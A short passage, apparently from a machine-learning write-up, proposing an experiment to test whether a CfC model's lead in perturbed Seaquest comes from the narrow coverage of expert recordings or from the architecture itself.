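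An experiment could test whether narrow recordings caused the differences between the architectures. Each architecture would train once on expert episodes alone and once on a mix of expert episodes and its own labelled episodes, with the same total number of steps. If the CfC's lead in perturbed Seaquest disappeared with the mixed data, the lead probably depended on the narrow coverage of the expert's recordings. If the lead remained, the architecture itself would be a more likely cause.
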